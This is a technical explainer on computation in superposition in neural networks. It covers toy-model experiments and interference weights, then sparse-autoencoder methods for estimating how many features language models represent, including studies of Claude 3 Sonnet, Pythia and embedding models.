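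Standard search methods based on sorting can find a pair that satisfies d such comparisons in roughly n × (log n)^d steps, without going through all n² pairs. If d grows more slowly than D/log D, and D is a multiple of log n, then (log n)^d grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. So does the number of patterns, 2^d. The whole search would then take little more than n steps, which the conjecture rules out. (This outline leaves out the work of finding the network's weights.)

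For neurons with limited precision, counting bits gives a similar conclusion without any conjecture. A million ANDs that share no inputs can be on or off in 2^1,000,000 combinations, and representing them all takes at least 125,000 neurons at 8 bits each. Williams's remark therefore matters mainly for neurons with very precise outputs.

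## Whether small trained networks compute in superposition

In the last two sections, researchers chose the weights by hand or drew them at random. A layer with such weights can compute more functions than it has neurons, but training may never find suitable weights. Researchers can check this in small trained networks, where they know which functions the network should compute and can inspect every weight. A network computes in superposition if it computes more non-linear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons with an activation function.

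### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues ran the first such test by training networks to output the absolute value of every feature. The feature values now range from −1 to 1, and the network is

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

where W₁ and W₂ are separate tables of weights, unlike in the storage toy model. A ReLU neuron responds to only one sign of a feature, but two neurons give the exact answer, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

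Forty neurons can compute the absolute values of 20 features in this way. When Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons on 100 features, the neurons went from handling one feature each to handling several as the data became sparser. Computing the absolute values required the neurons' ReLUs, so the shared neurons were computing as well as storing features.

They also found pairs of neurons in which one cancels an error that the other causes. In their illustration, the first neuron has weights of 2 and −1/2 for two features, a and b, so it outputs ReLU(2a − b/2). Half of this output is added to the answer for |a|, and twice the output is added to the answer for |b|.

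If only b is active, at −1, the neuron outputs 0.5. The answer for |b| is 1, which is right, and the answer for |a| is 0.25 instead of 0. If only a is active, at 1, the neuron outputs 2. The answer for |a| is right, but the answer for |b| is 4 instead of 0. With equal weights, each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's answer, so the unequal weights reduce the error in |a| and increase the error in |b|.

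The second neuron, which responds when a is positive, has a large negative weight to the answer for |b|. If it contributes −5 when a is 1, the total for |b| is −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The network now makes a large error only when both features are active. For example, when a is 1 and b is −1, the answer for |b| is 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1.

This experiment doesn't measure how much extra computation the sharing allows. Elhage and colleagues point out that they can't compare losses at different sparsities, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Each feature also had only 80% of the importance of the one before, so the 20 most important features made up about 99% of the total. A network could have ignored the other 80 with little effect on its loss.

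### Networks trained on logic

In the network that Adler and Shavit built by hand, each AND has its own set of neurons, and both of the AND's inputs feed into that set. In 2025, they and Alistarh looked for this arrangement in trained networks. Shi and colleagues report that the three researchers trained two-layer networks on formulas made of two-input ANDs and found the arrangement in the signs of the learned weights.

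In this arrangement, each input has positive weights to the neurons of every AND it belongs to. The pattern of signs would be different if each input used the same set of neurons for every AND. The signs therefore show how the network combines two inputs, but not how large the remaining errors are.

Adam Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs (universal AND). In *Compressed Computation* (2025), each input and output has its own dimension, and only the layer between them is narrow. The trained networks solved the task without using the random subsets of inputs in Hänni and colleagues' hand-built design. An earlier post by Newgas, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, describes the learned circuit as dense, meaning every neuron helps compute every output. Newgas argues that this circuit is better than the hand-built one and may help explain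 why probes so often find XORs in trained networks.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. With 100 inputs, each input appears in 99 of the ANDs. If each AND used five random neurons out of 50, each input would connect to almost all 50, so the connections would still be dense.

As the previous section showed, every AND can also be read from the neurons of a random layer taken together. A fair comparison for a trained universal-AND network is therefore a network with random, fixed hidden weights and trained output weights. Any advantage the fully trained network has over this one comes from what its hidden layer learned.

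### A hundred ReLUs on fifty neurons

The most closely studied case is a network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test methods for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. It has 100 input features with values between −1 and 1, and 50 ReLU neurons without biases. A fixed random matrix of weights gives each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons take their inputs from this space and add their outputs to it, so the original input also passes through (a residual connection). The same fixed weights then turn the 1,000 numbers back into 100 outputs.

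The target for each output is x + ReLU(x). The residual connection seems to supply x, which would leave the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs. This setup became known as compressed computation, a phrase Newgas also used for his title.

If each neuron serves only one feature, 50 neurons can compute the ReLUs of 50 features exactly and ignore the other 50. The ReLU of an active feature has an average square of 1/6, because half the values are negative and the squares of the others average 1/3. Ignoring half the features therefore gives a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike. Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more ReLUs than it had neurons.

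Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first posted in 2025, traced the gain to the residual connection. The 100 random directions are only nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Each feature therefore leaks a little into the other outputs, and the residual connection supplies x − Mx instead of x, where M is a table of these overlaps with their signs reversed. To reach the target, the neurons have to produce

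ReLU(x) + Mx

The network is thus equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons that trains on this mixed target. Bhagat and colleagues could then change M and see what happened:

- With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat 0.0833.
- With random numbers in M, the advantage returned. If the random table was also symmetric, the results matched the original network's almost exactly.
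- As the typical size of the entries in M rose from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until the size was about 0.03 and then rose again.

Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection only made training easier. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing to train it on the target without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the level of a network that ignores half the features. If the network had already learned to compute 100 ReLUs, it should have kept some of its advantage over that level.

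### Where the gain came from

Linear algebra explains most of these results. When one feature is active with a positive value, every neuron's output is proportional to that value, because the neurons have no biases. On such inputs the network is a linear map from 100 features to 100 outputs that passes through 50 numbers. Without mixing, each feature should come out unchanged, but a linear map through 50 numbers loses at least 50 features' worth of variation, as the first section explained. So the loss on inputs with one active feature can't fall below 0.0833, however the network shares its neurons.

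With mixing, the ideal linear map is I + M, where I leaves its input unchanged. The combined map multiplies some of 100 perpendicular directions by up to about 1.6 and others by as little as 0.4. The network can reproduce the 50 directions with the largest factors and drop the rest, which contribute less to the loss.

For a random symmetric M with entries of about 0.03, the dropped directions add about 0.047 to the loss. For negative values, the target contains only the mixing, and ignoring it adds another 0.017. The total is 0.064, close to the trained network's 0.06. The estimate is lowest when the entries are about 0.028, close to the size that worked best in the experiments. None of this gain requires more than 50 ReLUs.

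The trained weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions their neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space that I + M stretches most. They don't claim the explanation is complete, since a network they built by hand from M had a loss below 0.0833 but still higher than the trained network's. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. These gaps matter less for the main conclusion, because the limit of 0.0833 for one active feature doesn't depend on any training run.

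### Training on fourth powers

The same limit shows that squared error was a poor test. Suppose a network spreads its 50 neurons evenly over 100 features, and one feature is active at value 1. The best linear map outputs 0.5 for that feature and is off by about 0.05 on each of the other 99, so the total squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A network that gets half the features exactly right and outputs 0 for the rest has a squared error of 0 when the active feature is in the first half and 1 when it isn't, which also averages 0.5. Training on squared error therefore does not favor sharing neurons among features.

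Fourth powers give large errors much more weight. The average is still 0.5 for the network that ignores half the features, but 0.063 for the even network. Multiplying all the even network's outputs by 1.64 raises the active feature's output to 0.82 and the other errors to about 0.08, and reduces the total to 0.0056.

Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on the original model, suggested changing the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried an L^4 loss in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had worked on both the original model and the critique. The two removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each of the 100 features active with probability 0.02.

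When trained on squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. With squared error, the standard deviation of the error across features was 99.9% of the average. It was 3% to 5% of the average with every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8. Ten training runs at each exponent gave nearly the same figures.

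In the trained network, each feature has large positive weights (about 0.34) to five to seven neurons, which form its code, and small negative weights (about −0.02) to the others. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When a feature is active at a positive value, the neurons in its code respond and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The output weights are nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse is the closest thing to an inverse for a table that turns 100 numbers into 50.

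To check that the codes identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's neuron outputs to the neurons in another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. They also replaced all the network's weights with a simple recipe that has only three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in the code, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse.

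| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Three-number recipe with the trained network's codes | 1.13 |
| Three-number recipe with the best hand-designed codes | 1.12 |
| Three-number recipe with random codes | 1.9 |
| Half the features exact, a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

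The best hand-designed codes use five neurons per feature, assign the same number of features to every neuron, and keep the overlaps between codes small. They do as well as the learned codes, so the exact choice of neurons matters little. The remaining gap comes from the sizes of the weights. Neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights. This accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the large weights, and the rest is unexplained.

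This is good evidence of computation in superposition, in the sense that the network computes 100 functions roughly instead of 50 exactly. It can't beat the 50-exact network on squared error when one feature is active, since the limit of 0.0833 still applies. Its output for a lone positive feature is about 0.81 times the correct value, close to the 0.82 calculated above. When that feature's value is 1, the error is about 0.2, whereas a feature that the 50-exact network ignores has an error of 1. If the allowed read-out error is 0.5, only the network that shares its neurons computes every feature on such inputs.

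Training networks on fourth powers is unusual, but other tasks may also favour many rough answers over a few exact ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe work by Gibson in 2026 in which a network trained to mark active inputs, with the same output whatever an input's size, also learned binary codes. When they trained a version of their own network about ten times as large, it again spread its error over all the features, but they didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.

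The codes resemble the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues propose. But their proof concerns on/off features and guarantees a small error on every allowed input. Shi and colleagues point out that the trained network has no such guarantee. It also has only one layer of neurons, so it doesn't show whether errors stay small over several layers.

### Connections that exist only because features share neurons

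Superposition makes a network's weights hard to interpret, even when researchers know its features. If two layers hold their features in superposition, we can calculate how strongly each feature in the first layer affects each feature in the second, but many of these connections have no purpose and exist only because the features share neurons. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

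In the pentagon from the storage toy model, for example, each of the five features should affect only its own output, but overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 also connect it to the other four. So 20 of the 25 connections are interference weights.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first counts any difference between a connection and its counterpart in an ideal network without superposition. The second measures how much removing the connection changes the loss. Removing a real connection raises the loss, while removing an interference weight lowers it or has no effect. The two definitions can give different results for the same connection. The connection of −0.81 is far from its ideal value of 0, but it does no harm when only one feature is active, because the final ReLU removes its effect.

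They trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starts and compared their connections. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of a one-layer language model, had found a similar pattern, which suggests that interference weights also occur outside toy models.

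Comparing two networks doesn't always distinguish the two kinds of connection. In the experiments on correlated features described earlier, separately trained networks ended up with similar overlaps, so their interference weights would agree too. Olah and colleagues also saw different runs reach the same arrangement in some of their settings.

Ignoring small connections doesn't solve the problem either. In a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task than copying, many real connections were no larger than the interference weights. Measuring the effect of every connection on the loss would work in principle, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. Two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion connections between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tested measures that need less computation, such as a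 connection's average effect on the next feature, and found some of them promising. They describe the whole note as preliminary.

A single weight can also serve two features. Suppose a network stores two positive features as opposite directions in one dimension and has to double both. One weight of 2 doubles both, and a ReLU on each output separates them. Dividing that weight between the two features makes little sense, so methods that treat a network's weights as a sum of separate parts may fail on networks that compute in superposition.

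### What a convincing demonstration must rule out

A network can score well in several ways without computing all the functions it seems to compute. An experiment first has to rule out help from the target itself, as with the mixing term. The network might also compute some functions well and output a constant for the others, so the experiment has to compare it with the best network of that kind, at the same sparsity and with the same loss function. The error for each function is more informative here than the total error. The fourth-power experiment passes both tests, but the absolute-value experiment didn't include this comparison.

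A successful probe is weak evidence too, because an untrained layer can pass the same test. Stronger evidence comes from changing the neuron outputs and checking that the right answer changes, as in the code-swapping test. The weights should also explain the result, but a connection between two features doesn't by itself show that the network uses it, because it may be an interference weight.

In a deeper network, one would also need to show that later layers use the computed features. The single-layer experiments can't test this because their outputs are the final answers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition still arises with several layers and bottlenecks, and whether training produces anything like the error correction in the hand-built networks.

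## What is known about the number of features in language models

In the small networks of the previous section, researchers chose the features themselves, so they knew m and could set k. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers have to estimate the total number of features, the number active at once and the overlaps between their directions. These estimates depend heavily on the method.

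### Counting with a sparse autoencoder

Most counts come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a language model's activation vectors. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

f_i = ReLU(b_i · (x − c) + t_i)

x′ = c + f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f_m a_m

Here x is the activation vector and f_i is the estimated value of feature i. The autoencoder learns a probe vector b_i and a unit-length representation vector a_i for each feature, along with the constants c and t_i. Training minimises the average of

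‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x′. The second term, whose strength λ the researchers choose, pushes most feature values to zero. Some newer autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the largest values for each input and set the rest to zero.

The directions a_i form the dictionary, and the feature count is the number of them that are ever active. The researchers set the size of the dictionary before training, and the count can't exceed it.

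Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, or 1 to 256 per neuron, on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The 2026 version of the paper gives the size of their largest dictionary as 34 million directions. Not all of these directions were in use. According to one reader's notes, *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, the share of "dead" directions, which stayed inactive over ten million tokens, rose with the size of the dictionary.

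Google DeepMind (2025) has since released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models. Google's documentation page *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* lists dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million directions, and generally recommends the middle two sizes. Users choose among these sizes, which are not estimates of m.

### Why larger dictionaries find more

A larger dictionary can add features that a smaller one missed, but it can also divide one of the smaller dictionary's features into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one direction responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 directions, three responded to it: one mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 directions, many more did.

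Splitting features can lower the training loss even when there are no new features to find. Suppose every input shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, and the layer represents these 20 features in perpendicular directions, always with value 1. A dictionary of 20 directions can have one for each feature, so a red square activates two of them and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A dictionary of 100 can have one for each combination of shape and colour. The red-square direction lies halfway between "red" and "square" and needs a value of 1.41 to reproduce the same activation vector, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector exactly, so the larger one has the lower loss.

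The count can also be too low. Without further assumptions, an autoencoder can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, choosing the right size matters less than it seems, because each size gives a valid description at its own level of detail. It would also mean that the size of any particular dictionary isn't the number of features in the layer.

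### Training the same autoencoder twice

If an autoencoder found the features a layer really represents, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 directions each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the directions of the two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its probe vector and its representation vector were both paired with the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

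Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 directions each shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. In total, about 103,000 directions appeared only once, three times the number in a single dictionary.

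Many of these directions were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated. So a single run misses features that another run finds, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming it lists every feature.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Disagreement was greater with larger dictionaries and decreased with longer training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty described above. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local minima. The layer may therefore still have a definite set of features, but one training run can't reliably find it.

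### Weighting features by use

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, avoid counting every direction equally. They add up each feature's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share p_i. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6.

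To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on each. The measured values had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. In another small network, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting.

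They then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, using existing autoencoders. In one early MLP layer, 21,000 directions were active. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer (roughly 11 per neuron), but a figure caption gives 10,000 (roughly 20 per neuron).

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. This is doubtful for independent features, because the four in the example need four dimensions to avoid interference even if three of them are rarely active. F is more useful for comparing networks measured in the same way, as Bereska and colleagues also recommend.

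### Overlaps between token vectors

Overlaps are easiest to measure at a language model's output, where the vectors to compare are known. To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final activation vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats the tokens as features. A typical model has more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors have to overlap.

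Liu and colleagues measured the overlaps in four families of models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After they rescaled the vectors to length 1, the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, as it does for random directions.

They think this helps explain why wider models predict text better. They trained a toy model on features of unequal frequency, with an added training term that either pushed every representation vector towards length 1 or shrank them all. When the term pushed lengths towards 1, the network represented all the features, and its error fell as 1/d for a wide range of frequency patterns, because interference contributes squared overlaps to the error. When the term shrank the vectors, the network dropped the rare features, and the error depended on how common the dropped features were.

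In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/d^0.91, so doubling the width removed about 47% of it. The match with the toy model is suggestive, but wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation needs the loss from limited depth to fall at a similar rate. The measurement also doesn't help estimate m, because a model's designers fix the number of tokens before training.

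### How many features are active at once

Deng, Tao and Benton made an early attempt to measure k in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023). They decomposed activation vectors into sparse sums of directions and divided the total of the coefficients by the largest one. Three equal coefficients give 3, while coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give 2, so weak features count for less. They preferred a second version, which adds a penalty for the part of the vector that the sum doesn't reconstruct.

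The token embeddings of several small models scored much lower than random Gaussian vectors, as expected if they are sparse sums. In four small BERT models, the first and last layers were the sparsest. But on artificial data the estimates were accurate only up to about 20 active features and then levelled off, so the method can't distinguish 50 from 200. It may also fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian.

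Claude 3 Sonnet has an average of fewer than 300 active features per token, according to the reader's notes mentioned above. This number also depends on the sparsity penalty, but we can use it to check the feature count against the theory. Suppose the layer represented 34 million independent on/off features, with 300 active at a time. Reading them to within 0.5 on most inputs would take about 54,000 dimensions, by the earlier formula for random directions. If the layer has only a few thousand dimensions, as is common, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Most of the 300 might be only weakly active, which would reduce the interference, or many of the 34 million might be combinations of a smaller set, like the red square.

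### When the number of features has one answer

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask when a layer's features are uniquely determined. The same three researchers had proved the k² bound for linear reading. Their new theorem assumes that

- every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k out of m directions, with no negative values,
- no combination of up to 2k of these directions comes close to cancelling out, and
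- every set of k features occurs together on some inputs, with values that vary freely.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the second condition can describe all the activation vectors exactly with fewer than k active features. A dictionary with fewer than m directions must use at least 2k of them on some input. Any other dictionary with the same m and k has the same directions in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the features of this dictionary atomic.

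The hardest part of the proof is to show that a rival dictionary with fewer than 2k active features needs at least m directions. The values of any k atomic features vary freely, so the activation vectors they produce fill a k-dimensional space. Only finitely many sets of rival directions can be active, so the directions in one of these sets must combine to produce every vector in that space. Peng and colleagues use this to link each atomic direction to the rival directions that combine to produce it, and prove that every group of atomic directions is linked to at least as many rival directions. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, each atomic direction can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary has at least m directions.

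The example of shapes and colours shows why the third condition matters. Describing each input as one of 100 combinations took fewer active features than describing it with the 20 parts, but only because every value was 1. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, a single direction could no longer reproduce every red square. But the condition is hard to meet, because even the most unlikely combination of k features would have to occur on some possible text.

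### Testing the theory on real dictionaries

A second theorem covers autoencoders that, like real ones, are too small to hold every feature and don't reconstruct activation vectors exactly. If the number of active features is set correctly, a dictionary that is nearly as good as its size allows approximately recovers every feature whose frequency is above a fixed multiple of the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit.

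This guarantee can be weak. Suppose a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/r^a, where r is its rank from most to least common. A dictionary of s directions is then guaranteed to recover on the order of s^(1−1/a) features. Ignoring the unspecified constant, a dictionary of 131,072 directions would recover about 362 features if a = 2, but only about three if a = 1.1. Liu and colleagues found an exponent close to 1 for tokens. In simulations, however, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

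Researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 90 million texts and looked for matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 directions had a match in every larger dictionary. Among dictionaries of 16,384 directions trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. That is about 4,300 to 9,700 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in either model. Principal component analysis, used for comparison, gave a median of 1%.

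The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found examples, including a feature for words beginning with "a". As the dictionaries grew, it split into features for "ab", "ap" and so on, then reappeared alongside them at the largest sizes. It never disappeared when they allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries, so some of the splitting in earlier work may come from too strong a sparsity penalty. The directions for different opening letters also overlapped less in larger dictionaries, with the median cosine similarity falling from 0.144 at 32,000 directions to 0.008 at 131,000.

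These results make it more plausible that a layer has a definite number of features. They conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's results than they first appear to, because the theory predicts that autoencoders will agree mainly on common features. Paulo and Belrose found that all their autoencoders shared the most active features and none shared the rarest, although many unshared features were also fairly common.

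But a stable direction may still be a combination of features, such as "red square", which could recur in every large dictionary if it keeps occurring in the data. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on the internal layers of models that generate text, and they don't estimate m, which they expect to be very large. They recovered known features best with the two largest dictionaries they tried, so there was no clear size at which a bigger dictionary stopped helping.

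### Features that are not single directions

All these counts assume that a feature is one direction. Bereska and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found language models that represent concepts of time in circles. If a model places the seven days of the week on a circle in a plane, the days could be counted as one two-dimensional feature, two directions or seven separate features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders may divide up such a shape differently on each run, which could explain part of the disagreement between runs.

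Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce curved shapes if their values are correlated. In their dictionaries, small sets of features reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. The toy model trained on Wikipedia supports this, since its months formed a circle even though each month was a separate feature by design. So a circle alone doesn't show how many features there are. Their argument shows that the atomic theory is compatible with these shapes, but not that it describes them better than a theory with multi-dimensional features.

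Features that are active on most inputs raise a different problem, because superposition depends on sparsity. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that sort or reverse a sequence, tasks in which most features are probably in constant use. When they compressed these networks, the number of effective features never rose above the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed. In a large model, however, a few dense features would use only a small share of the dimensions. If 100 of them each took a whole dimension in a layer of 4,096, the sparse features would still have 3,996 to share.

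### Whether the model uses the features

A dictionary can reconstruct activation vectors well without matching anything the network uses. Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful decoder might recover features that the network can't access, so they preferred the sparse autoencoder, whose probes work much like the neurons of an MLP layer. This choice doesn't remove the problem, because simple probes can read features even from a random layer.

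A feature's effect on the model's output is better evidence, and it provides an independent check because the autoencoder isn't trained on that output. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two separately trained models and found one pair that responded to almost the same text (a correlation of 0.98) but had negatively correlated effects on the vocabulary as a whole. Both features strongly raised the probability of the one token that usually came next, and their other effects looked like interference. Bereska and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a feature's value predictably altered a model's behaviour. Such experiments can show that a model responds to particular directions, but not that it uses the other directions in a dictionary of millions.
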